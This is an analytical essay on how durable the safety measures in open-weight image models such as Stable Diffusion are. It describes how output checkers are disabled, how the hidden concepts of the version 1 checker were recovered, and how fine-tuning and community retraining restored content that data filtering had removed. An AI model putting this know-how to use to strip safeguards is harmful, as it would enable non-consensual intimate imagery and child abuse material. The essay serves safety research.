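# Open-weight image models as a natural experiment in how durable safety training is

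## How open-weight image models work, and where a safety measure can sit

An open-weight image model turns a written description into a picture, and anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters, called weights. The best-known family is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022 with researchers from LMU Munich and the company Runway. Before that, leading image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 ran only on their owners' servers, where the owners could screen every request.

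Developers have tried several ways to stop open-weight models from producing sexual images. The gravest concerns are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Users kept some of these measures, removed others, and sometimes continued using an older model that lacked them. Much of this happened in public, which left a record of how long each measure lasted after the developer lost control of the model.

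### From text to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the three-part design behind Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt, the user's written description, into lists of numbers. An autoencoder translates between pictures and a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, which keeps what a viewer would notice and drops the finest detail. A denoising network, of a type called a U-Net, produces the latent for a new picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by the encoded prompt.

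Training the U-Net is a guessing exercise. The developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it to a latent, mixes in some random noise, and has the network estimate what the noise was. Training then adjusts the weights to shrink the average squared error of that estimate:

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

Here ε is the noise, z_t is the latent after t steps of noise, τ(y) is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. A network that estimates the noise well across a vast number of captioned pictures has in effect learned what pictures with a given caption tend to look like.

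Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, typically tens of times. The prompt guides every step through cross-attention, which lets each region of the latent draw on the words relevant to it. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

People can run these models at home because of the compression. Rombach and colleagues tested several settings, including a factor of 8, which turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into a 64-by-64 grid with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process. Training the first Stable Diffusion from scratch, however, took about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time and cost around $600,000.

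The ability to depict something is spread through the weights, mainly those of the U-Net, and nothing in this process works like a list of permitted subjects. Developers usually train only the U-Net and use a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*). If the training pictures included a lot of explicit material, the U-Net learned to draw that too.

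### What publishing the weights allows

Someone who uses a model through a company's website controls little more than the prompt. The company can refuse the request, close the account or replace the model at any time. Someone who runs the model on their own computer also controls the starting noise, the surrounding code and the weights, and nobody else sees their prompts.

Publication is also irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model downloaded over 3 million times a month, because it cannot recall copies people already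 have. Image models also stay in use long after release. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes in one online community, attributed 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family, almost four years after its first release.

The same freedom lets outside researchers examine a model closely, and people have adapted Stable Diffusion to medical imaging and even music generation. Any safety measure that blocked all modification would also block this work.

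### Four kinds of safety measure

Licence terms sit outside the pipeline. Stability AI attached a licence and a user agreement to its first release, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. Users can ignore them and the model will run the same, though a company with a reputation to protect may still take notice. Of ten widely used open-weight video generators that Kamachee and colleagues checked, five had licences that mention non-consensual intimate imagery. Only two developers reported filtering explicit training data, one in a single sentence and the other by email, and none reported training the finished model to suppress such content.

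A safety checker is a separate classifier that runs after the decoder and blocks a finished image if it looks explicit. A user can disable it by deleting or editing a little of the code that runs the model, which is why Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of safeguards specific to open-weight models. On a company's server, the same checker can be a serious obstacle because the user cannot change that code.

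Concept erasure means training or editing a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) separates methods that change the weights from methods that leave the weights alone and steer each picture away from the unwanted content during generation. Anyone who holds the weights can delete the steering code. Removing erasure from the weights themselves is harder and generally requires some retraining, though Kamachee and colleagues describe most current methods as brittle, and a cleverly chosen prompt sometimes gets past them. Erasure also gives no protection if the developer has already published the unerased version.

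The earliest safety measure is data filtering, in which the developer removes unwanted material from the training data before training the model. Stability AI did this with explicit images for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Creţu and colleagues point out that removing CSAM alone would not be enough, because image models can combine things they have only seen separately. A model trained on some pictures of children and others of adult sexual content might still put the two together, so the developer has to filter out at least one of these wider categories. To defeat data filtering, a user must retrain the model on pictures of whatever is missing.

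### Why retraining is cheap

"Retraining" an image model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples, rather than repeating the $600,000 training run. The model's weights already encode light, texture, anatomy and the meaning of most words, so fine-tuning only has to add to the weights or shift them. The original is the base model, and any model someone else makes from it by further training is a derived model.

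Ordinary fine-tuning still adjusts every weight and produces a file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids both costs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and it works equally well on image models. A neural network consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a correction to it, made by multiplying two thin matrices:

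W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. B starts as all zeros, so before training the correction is zero and the model behaves exactly as its developer released it.

Full fine-tuning of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix adjusts 1,000,000 numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 8,000 in B and 8,000 in A, or 1.6% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as r(n_in + n_out) for LoRA at rank r, compared with n_in × n_out for full fine-tuning. At a fixed rank, LoRA's share therefore shrinks as the matrix grows, falling to about 0.4% for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8.

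Hu and colleagues conjectured that such a small correction can be enough because the change a model needs to learn a new task is itself simple. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice. LoRA cut the file to be stored from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can keep one copy of the base model and swap small LoRA files in and out, or merge one into the weights permanently. Hosting sites, where people publish and download models, can carry thousands of these files.

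Personalisation is fine-tuning on a few pictures so that a model can depict one particular person or object. Creţu and colleagues report that three to ten pictures are enough. In their experiments on the Stable Diffusion 1.x design, personalisation took 36 minutes on one GPU and a LoRA fine-tune on 1,000 images took 16. 150,000 GPU-hours is roughly half a million times as long as 16 minutes, though the processors differed, so the comparison is inexact.

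### Suppressed ability and missing ability

A model may fail to produce an explicit image because it never learned how, or because it learned from its training data and its developer later trained it not to. These cases can be hard to tell apart from the models' outputs. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) observe that a model with an erased concept responds to the relevant prompt with a coherent picture of something else, and that an unmodified model does much the same when the prompt is gibberish. A harmless picture is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

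"When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?" proposes two ways erasure might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model may still be able to draw it. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept however a user approaches it, and pictures of related things tend to get worse too. Only destruction-based removal leaves the model close to one that never learned the concept.

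The same division exists among language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares models whose training data excluded certain biology texts with models that were trained on those texts and then trained to suppress the knowledge. It quotes Jain and colleagues' earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath and that a little more fine-tuning can revive. Refusal training, which teaches a language model to decline requests it may still be able to fulfil, leaves the ability in place in the same way.

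If the ability is only suppressed, a user may need just a few examples to restore it. If it is missing, the user has to teach it, which takes suitable pictures with usable captions and more training. Data filtering should therefore outlast concept erasure, and both should outlast a safety checker. The difference in effort has to be measured, and it may not always be large, because an ability can be only partly missing. A model trained without nude images has still learned from images of faces, skin, swimwear and classical sculpture, and fine-tuning builds on that.

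### What would count as a natural experiment

The ideal test would be to release two models that differ only in one safety measure and compare how the public used them, but nobody could ethically run that trial with sexual abuse as the outcome. Health researchers facing similar limits use natural experiments, which *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* defines as events outside a researcher's control that divide a population into groups with different exposure to something. The classic example is John Snow's work on cholera in Victorian London. Two water companies served the same streets, but one had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, so Snow could compare deaths among their customers.

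Here the models correspond to the households and the safety measure to the water supply. The comparison is more informative the more the models resemble each other in other ways. Ideally, they would come from the same developer, have similar design and quality, and be released close together to the same users. Successive versions of Stable Diffusion come closest to this among the models available.

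According to *Natural Experiments*, selective exposure spoils such a study because the groups also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Stability AI did not choose at random which version of its model to train on filtered data. Version 2 had filtered training data, but it also had a different text encoder and a higher resolution than version 1. Kamachee and colleagues name design changes and user preferences as possible explanations for why people treated the two versions so differently.

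A subtler difficulty is that a user who dislikes a filtered model can go back to an unfiltered one the same afternoon, whereas Snow's households could not easily change their water company. If few people restore the missing content to the filtered model, restoring it may be hard, or they may not need to because the unfiltered model is available. We cannot tell which from the record of that filtered model alone.

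Controlled experiments can close part of that gap. Creţu and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch with the same starting weights, data order and random noise, so that only the filter differed. They had the resources for only small training sets, and for legal and ethical reasons they had to study a harmless stand-in, pictures of children wearing glasses. Laboratory studies also lack a community of thousands of hobbyists with free time.

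### Durability as a cost

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a user can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Durability here therefore means how much time, money, data and skill it takes to undo a safety measure while keeping the model useful. Someone who restores explicit content but ruins the model's ability to draw faces and hands has not really succeeded.

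Creţu and colleagues put the time cost into a formula. Let t₁ be the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time to generate and check one image, and Q the number of attempts needed to get the unwanted result with high probability. The total is

t₁ + t₂ × Q

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10%, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of success, which takes minutes at a few seconds per image. A company that runs its own model can try to make Q very large and cut off users who keep trying. A developer who publishes weights cannot rely on that, because users can raise p by changing the model first. The defence then has to rest on t₁, so Creţu and colleagues set the target that adapting the model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch, and an adaptation time of 16 minutes falls far short of this.

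Researchers often report durability as the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands, which can mislead. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) recommends tracking harmfulness and usefulness as the number of steps grows, rather than judging the model at a single step count. It also repeats an older remark from computer security research that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it an open question whether the difficulty of obtaining training data can delay attackers for longer.

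Skill is the hardest of the four requirements to measure and has probably fallen the most. Creţu and colleagues describe tutorials that demand little technical knowledge and web services that personalise a model with one click. All four requirements apply mainly to whoever undoes a safety measure first. Once that person uploads a derived model or a LoRA file, everyone else only has to find and download it.

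## What Stability AI removed and restored, 2022 to 2024

Between August 2022 and October 2024, Stability AI released five generations of Stable Diffusion and several times changed how it handled explicit training images.

| Version | Weights published | Explicit pictures in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 22 August 2022 | Left in |
| 1.5 | October 2022, by Runway | Left in |
| 2.0 | 24 November 2022 | Removed if they scored above 0.1 for explicitness |
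| 2.1 | 7 December 2022 | Cut-off raised to 0.98 for the last stage of training |
| SDXL | 26 July 2023 | Not disclosed |
| 3 Medium | 12 June 2024 | Filtered, cut-off not disclosed |
| 3.5 | October 2024 | Filtered, cut-off not disclosed |

### Version 1: a checker in the code

The training pictures for version 1 came from LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion captioned image links that the German non-profit LAION released in March 2022. LAION took the links from a web crawl and discarded pairs whose caption did not seem to fit the picture. The dataset still contained a lot of pornography, and Stability AI trained on it.

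That left the safety checker as the only technical barrier, and it was added late. Stability AI gave researchers the model 12 days before the public release. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) traces the checker to a code change three days before the public release.

The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. The developers had embedded 17 words or phrases in advance and stored the results. When Stable Diffusion finishes a picture, CLIP embeds that too, and the checker compares it with each stored concept by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction:

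cos(x, cᵢ) = (x · cᵢ) / (‖x‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

Here x is the embedding of the picture and cᵢ is the embedding of the i-th concept. Each concept has its own threshold tᵢ, and the checker replaces the picture with a black square if, for any of the 17,

cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ − δ

Normally δ is zero. The developers also stored three "special care" concepts, and if the picture is close enough to one of them, δ rises to 0.01, which makes the checker slightly stricter about everything else.

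The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them, to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues embedded candidate words until they found matches, recovering 15 of the 17 exactly and coming very close on the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the three special ones stand for depictions of children, so the list doesn't cover violence or gore.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Boykis reports in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that she got a black square when she asked for dolphins. When Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15, but it blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a paper on suppressing inappropriate output, used other classifiers because of these false positives, though it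 described the checker as adequate for warning users. Users therefore had a reason to switch the checker off even if they had no interest in explicit pictures.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a classifier, on by default, that removed outputs that "may not be desired by the model user". Switching it off took only a small change to the code, and the company presented this as a feature, saying that people could readily adjust the classifier's parameters. The classifier could still spare users images they didn't want, even if some people turned it off, but it was unlikely to stop anyone who wanted such images. Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums for explicit Stable Diffusion images, apparently because users had posted so many fake nudes of celebrities.

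### Version 1.5 and the dispute with Runway

In October 2022 Runway, which had helped develop the original model, put the weights of the next version, 1.5, on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to take them down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*, announced the request on the model's page on Hugging Face's behalf and invited both companies to explain themselves. Runway's chief executive replied that nobody had breached anyone's rights, pointed to the model's open licence and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing time. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

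Some commenters on that page suspected that Stability AI had been holding version 1.5 back until it could make explicit pictures harder to produce. The company was under political pressure at the time, as US congresswoman Anna Eshoo had urged the White House's security and science advisers to act on such models. One commenter argued that a version with a filter nobody could turn off would only lead fewer people to upgrade. About five weeks later, Stability AI released a version that tested this prediction.

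The episode matters for the durability of safety measures because Stability AI did not control its own release schedule. Several organisations had built the model and the licence allowed redistribution, so any of them could publish an unfiltered version while another was still deciding whether to filter.

### Version 2.0: removing one of two ingredients

With Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI moved the safety measure from the software to the training data. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a subset of LAION-5B, chosen for attractive pictures, from which Stability AI removed adult content with LAION's classifier. The classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be explicit. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, a copy of the developers' description, gives the cut-off as 0.1, with the comment "conservative".

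The low cut-off made the filter strict. If we read the scores as probabilities, Stability AI removed every picture with more than a one-in-ten chance of being explicit, including a great many that were not. LAION's classifier, like the checker, works from CLIP embeddings, so it probably makes mistakes similar to the one that blocked Boykis's dolphin pictures. Each mistake by the checker deprives one user of one picture, but the model never learns from a picture that the data filter wrongly removes.

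Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, explained the filter to users on the chat service Discord. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as saying, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." Explicit content was easier to give up, since a general-purpose image model that could not draw children would be of little use to illustrators, advertisers or parents. Creţu and colleagues later made much the same argument as Mostaque about models combining what they have learned separately.

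This is a good argument for filtering, but it is hard to reconcile with something else Mostaque told his critics. He said that anyone who wanted explicit content could fine-tune it back in, and compared the model to a pizza base that users could top themselves. He also said it is easier to add material to a model than to take it out. But version 2.0 could still draw children, so anyone who fine-tuned it to draw explicit content would bring back the combination he said an open model must not have, whether or not they intended to. One group of users, when it set out to raise money for its own explicit model, promised to leave children out of the new training pictures. That would not help, because the base model could already draw children.

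The filter could still do some good. People who downloaded the model and left it unchanged got one with little explicit material in it, and those who wanted more had to modify it or find a version someone else had modified.

Stability AI did not keep the checker as a backup. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the fast.ai forum, a user who ran a Twitter bot found that version 2 had no checker on by default. The user added the one from version 1.5 and reported that explicit pictures were still trivial to produce. The file list of the next release, *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, has no folder for a checker either.

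Kamachee and colleagues quote other users who abandoned version 2.0 because it could produce no explicit content at all, which seems to contradict the forum user's report. The users may have wanted different things. An occasional nude is a problem for the owner of a public bot but not much use to someone who wants pornography. A filter that misses some pictures, and a training set that includes paintings and sculpture, could leave a model able to produce a nude now and then but very poor at producing pornography. None of these users tested the model systematically.

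### What the users were angry about

Users reacted angrily to Stable Diffusion 2. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* described "a step back" and "a regression" as the mildest comments on the main Stable Diffusion forum. Others accused the company of censorship, and a moderator of a community for explicit images complained that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain subjects.

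The filter explains only part of this, because version 2.0 also replaced the text encoder. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images it never disclosed, and version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which LAION trained on its own public data. Prompts that users had spent months refining stopped working. The new model could no longer imitate Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name users routinely added to prompts, and it was worse at depicting celebrities.

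According to The Algorithmic Bridge, people were angriest about the loss of artists' names, which Stability AI had deliberately removed from the captions. Mostaque denied removing them, writing that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not. His account is more believable, since a change of encoder would cause the same loss even if nobody had edited the captions. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, nevertheless thought it reasonable to assume that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits.

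Users therefore had at least four complaints: no explicit content, no artists' styles, fewer celebrities, and people who looked wrong. Only the first and last are obviously connected to the filter, and the last may also be partly due to the encoder. The low use of version 2 in later years has the same mixture of causes.

In an interview during this period, Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022), Mostaque dismissed the people complaining online as 1% of his audience. He said he wanted to build for the other 99% and told Mercury, "I know this is the right move."

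### Version 2.1: thirteen days later

On 7 December 2022 Stability AI released version 2.1 with a much looser filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the first filter had improved pictures of buildings and landscapes but "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," the company wrote. It said the new setting still removed adult content, with fewer false positives.

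Stability AI raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98, so it now excluded only pictures that the classifier rated as almost certainly pornographic. A picture with a score of 0.9 could go in. Classifier scores are often poor estimates of probability, so that score does not mean a 90% chance that the picture was pornographic. Still, the pictures scoring between 0.1 and 0.98 must have included a good many explicit ones alongside the swimmers and sunbathers, and Stability AI did not say how many of each it had let back in.

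Stability AI had trained the smaller 2.0 model with the strict filter for 550,000 steps on low-resolution pictures and then 850,000 at the full 512 by 512 pixels. To make version 2.1, it trained that finished model for another 220,000 steps with the loose filter. This added about 16% to the total of 1.4 million steps, or 26% to those at full resolution. At the 2,048 pictures per step listed in the model card, the extra training used about 450 million pictures, counting repeats. Perhaps most of them would have passed the strict filter too.

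The larger model, which produces images of 768 by 768 pixels, got less training with the loose filter. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, another copy of the developers' notes, lists 55,000 further steps with the strict filter and then 155,000 with the loose one. The model had already trained for about 1.75 million steps before the filter was loosened, so the loose-filter steps added roughly 9%. Both copies mention the 0.98 cut-off near the top, but their general description of the training data, further down, still gives it as 0.1.

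Stability AI partly undid its own safety measure, using its own data and a cluster of 256 processors, so version 2.1 provides little evidence of what an outsider would have to spend. It does show that a model trained on strictly filtered data will learn more of the missing material if someone continues the training, which was Mostaque's point about the pizza base.

Stability AI reported that anatomy and hands had improved and that many old prompts worked again, but it gave no measurements of either. Besides the looser filter, it listed "more data" and more training as differences from version 2.0, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra training alone.

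Stability AI said it loosened the filter to improve pictures of people, which customers wanted and the strict filter had made worse. It did not say that it was bringing back explicit content, which few companies would want to announce. An inaccurate filter gives its opponents a respectable argument for loosening it. With a more precise classifier, the company would have faced a plainer choice between allowing explicit content and excluding it.

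People made few explicit derived models from versions 2.0 and 2.1 combined, which suggests that explicit use did not recover much. The loosening may have been too slight to matter for that purpose, or users may already have gone back to version 1.5.

### SDXL: a filter nobody described

Stability AI released SDXL, a larger model with a native resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, in July 2023. It used two text encoders, a new OpenCLIP one and the OpenAI one that users had missed. The technical report did not cover explicit material in the training data.

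Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the company appears to have gone back to training on explicit pictures after the backlash. Their evidence is that SDXL became a favourite base for explicit derived models, as version 1 had been and version 2 had not. This is suggestive, but people would also have chosen SDXL because it made better pictures and worked with their old prompts, and a popular model attracts people willing to train it to do whatever it can't. Stability AI could have settled the question by publishing one number, as it had for versions 2.0 and 2.1. Because it didn't, nobody outside the company can tell how much of SDXL's ability to make explicit pictures came from the developer and how much from users.

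### What was in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He compared entries with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images and found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION took down LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M.

Thiel's figure amounts to fewer than one entry in a million. It is a minimum, because fingerprints only match images that investigators have already catalogued, and many of the links no longer worked when he checked them. Thiel thought the abuse images probably had some influence on what Version 1 could produce, but not necessarily a large one, because the model had also learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. The finding also mattered because images of these victims had been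 used as training material.

LAION published a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. Anyone can train a new model on it, but it doesn't change the weights of version 1, which by then had been public for two years. Thiel had recommended that sites stop distributing models derived from version 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures to them.

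Pictures like those he found should score high for explicitness, so version 2.0's cut-off of 0.1 would probably have excluded most of them, over a year before anyone outside knew they were there. Even a cut-off of 0.98 might have caught many. Stability AI had not been looking for them specifically, but an advantage of filtering a broad category is that the developer does not need a list of the worst items in it.

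### Version 3: did filtering spoil the anatomy?

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024. Within hours, users were sharing generated images of people with fused limbs and missing body parts. Images of people lying on grass were the worst. Many blamed the company for filtering explicit material from the training data so thoroughly that the model had never learned what bodies look like. Within weeks, the company conceded that the release had not met expectations.

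The users had some grounds for this. In its March 2024 technical paper on version 3, Stability AI reported removing sexual content from the data before training. It had also admitted in 2022 that a strict filter had removed pictures of people, and that loosening the filter coincided with better anatomy. A classifier might well flag people lying down more often than people standing.

But filtering alone does not explain the failure very well. OpenAI had reported filtering explicit pictures out of the training data for DALL-E 2, and Kamachee and colleagues describe that model as a leap forward in photorealism. In its paper, Stability AI described one filtering procedure for a family of models of different sizes, including Medium, and reported that quality rose steadily with size up to 8 billion parameters, while Medium had 2 billion. Version 3 also replaced the U-Net with a different type of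 network, and several of the researchers who had created Stable Diffusion, including Robin Rombach, had left the company that spring.

Version 3.5 offers a partial test of whether filtering caused the trouble in June. Stability AI released a model of about 8 billion parameters in October 2024 and a new Medium model of 2.5 billion a week later. Users generally found bodies much improved, yet the company still described the training data as filtered. If it used the same filter, then filtering cannot have been the main cause of the earlier trouble. If it loosened the filter without saying so, unlike in 2022, when it did so openly, the users may have been right. Stability AI did not publish the filter's cut-off for either version, and it also changed the network and the training.

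A proper test would train the same network twice, once with each filter, and compare how well the two models draw clothed people. Version 2.1 comes closest among the public releases, but its extra training confounds the comparison. The evidence shows at most that strict filtering with an imprecise classifier can harm a model's ability to draw anatomy, and that it may have made a weak model worse in 2024.

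People also had reasons besides anatomy to pass over version 3. Its first licence restricted commercial use so unclearly that Civitai, the largest hosting site for derived image models, temporarily banned everything based on version 3. Stability AI rewrote the licence in July. In August, Rombach's new company, Black Forest Labs, released Flux, a rival open-weight model, and many users switched to it.

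When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5, it advertised how easy the model was to customise and said it had changed the network partly to make fine-tuning more stable. Its users wanted this, most of them for harmless reasons, but it also makes it easier to restore whatever the developer has filtered out. A developer who promotes an open-weight model as adaptable has little reason to make its safety measures hard to undo.

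### Pressure from users as a way to undo a safety measure

Measuring the durability of safety training by the resources needed to undo it assumes that someone other than the developer is trying to undo it. After users complained about the strict filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI itself partly reversed the filter's effects within two weeks, before many outsiders had tried to retrain the model. It did so at its own expense and with far more data than any hobbyist had.

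One company's history cannot show how often companies loosen safety filters after users complain, or how much the complaints contributed in this case. Stability AI might have loosened the filter for its paying customers even if nobody had complained on the forums, because the filtered model did produce worse pictures of people. The company also faced pressure to be cautious from politicians, child-protection groups and the prospect of lawsuits. By its own account, it was filtering sexual content again in 2024, despite the trouble this had caused it two years earlier.

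Users' strongest leverage was that they could keep using version 1 whatever Stability AI did next. Every filtered version had to compete with an unfiltered one that was free, familiar and already on their computers.

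## Who put the missing content back, and what it cost

According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque told critics of Stable Diffusion 2.0 that they could put explicit content back themselves, and suggested DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a particular person or object. Restoring a whole category of content takes much more training, and the groups that retrained image models on that scale spent from about $3,000 to several hundred thousand dollars. Most of them also wanted other improvements, usually better anime or cartoon characters, so their spending only roughly indicates the cost of restoring explicit content.

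### Unstable Diffusion's 75 million pictures

Unstable Diffusion was an online community for AI-generated pornography. In December 2022, within weeks of Stable Diffusion 2.0's release, it opened a Kickstarter crowdfunding campaign to train its own open-weight model. Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]* quotes the group's complaint that the last company to publish such models had given in to investors and released "a heavily neutered version of their previous model". The group avoided the word pornography in its pitch and, according to CBR's *Kickstarter Bans Project Involving AI Generated Art*, promised a model that could "better handle human anatomy".

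The group said $25,000 would pay for training on 75 million pictures. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* describes them as roughly equal parts anime and cosplay, artwork from portfolio sites, and photographs. According to CBR, 867 people pledged $56,177, an average of about $65 each.

Kickstarter suspended the campaign that same month and refunded everyone. Artists were protesting AI-generated images at the time, and the company's statement dealt mainly with artists. It said Kickstarter would consider whether a project's training data included artists' work without their consent and whether the project put anyone at risk of harm. Unstable Diffusion blamed "a loud subset of artists" and asked supporters to give money through its own website. The project does not seem to have produced an open-weight model trained on those 75 million pictures.

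The group raised twice its target from fewer than a thousand people, but it lost the money because it depended on a company that could refuse to handle the funds. Nobody found out whether the group could have trained a good model.

### The anime models

Hobbyists had already made Waifu Diffusion on a smaller budget by retraining Stable Diffusion to draw in the style of Japanese animation. An early release used only 56,000 pictures, according to the model card *waifu-diffusion*. Version 1.3 was out by 8 October 2022, less than seven weeks after its base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. harubaru's *Waifu Diffusion 1.3 Release Notes* give the computing cost as about $3,100, for ten days on eight rented GPUs.

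That paid for ten passes through 680,000 pictures, or 6.8 million training examples at about 46 cents per thousand. At the same rate, one pass through Unstable Diffusion's 75 million pictures would have cost about $34,000. The group's $25,000 estimate was therefore low but not far off, and the money it raised would have covered the computing.

Waifu Diffusion was cheap partly because other people had already prepared the data. The pictures came from a "booru", a type of image board where volunteers tag each picture with its characters, clothing, poses and other details. harubaru acknowledged that getting comparable data any other way would have been ruinously expensive. Casper and colleagues left open whether the difficulty of obtaining data could hinder people who want to undo a safety measure. That difficulty was unlikely to hinder anyone seeking drawn sexual content, because hobbyists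 had been collecting and labelling such pictures for years.

Version 1.3 started from an unfiltered model, so it shows the resources needed for retraining but not those needed to get past a filter. The next two releases are more relevant because they started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained mostly on strictly filtered data. harubaru's *Waifu Diffusion 1.4 Overview* describes a plan to continue from version 1.3 with 10 to 20 million pictures, but by 4 January 2023 version 1.4 was out and built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was then four weeks old. A test version of Waifu Diffusion 1.5 also started from 2.1 and added photographs. CafeAI's *Japanese Release Notes* for it mention a "substantial investment of time and computational resources" without giving a figure. They also list mosaic and bar censoring among the flaws that users should steer the model away from, which suggests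 that its training data included explicit drawings.

Filtering the base model's training data therefore did not deter these volunteers or delay them by more than a few weeks. But their goal was better anime, and nobody measured how much of the ability to generate explicit images their retraining restored.

NovelAI, an American subscription service for AI-assisted fiction, paid for the most influential anime model of the period, its own retrained version of Stable Diffusion. It launched an image generator using the model on 3 October 2022. Three days later, someone broke into its systems, and its code and model were soon circulating online. Hobbyists merged the stolen weights with those of other models by averaging the two sets of numbers, which requires no training.

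NovelAI had received Stable Diffusion before its public release, and described three months of technical work on it in a blog post. The original model had learned from square pictures cut from the centre of larger ones, so a picture labelled "crown" might no longer have a crown in it, and the model tended to draw people without heads or feet. NovelAI sorted its training pictures by shape and trained on each shape separately, with hardly any cropping. Developers shared techniques as well as weights, often through blog posts, and CafeAI used a version of this one in Waifu Diffusion 1.5.

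### Pony Diffusion

SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, attracted larger projects. The best known is Pony Diffusion V6 XL, which was on Hugging Face by mid-March 2024. Its maker, who goes by AstraliteHeart, wanted a model for cartoon characters, animals with human features, and ponies.

AstraliteHeart's page, *Pony Diffusion V6*, describes a training set of about 2.6 million pictures, split roughly equally between safe, questionable and explicit, which implies about 870,000 explicit pictures. AstraliteHeart removed explicit pictures of underage characters, but a model can still combine concepts it learned from separate pictures.

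Choosing and describing the pictures was much of the work. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart reports narrowing down about 10 million candidates and writing detailed captions for half of those chosen. Captioning for the next version would take as much time and resources as the training. AstraliteHeart calls making such models "a complex and costly endeavor, which is why there are so few of them". That claim comes just before an appeal for money, but the amount of selection and captioning described supports it.

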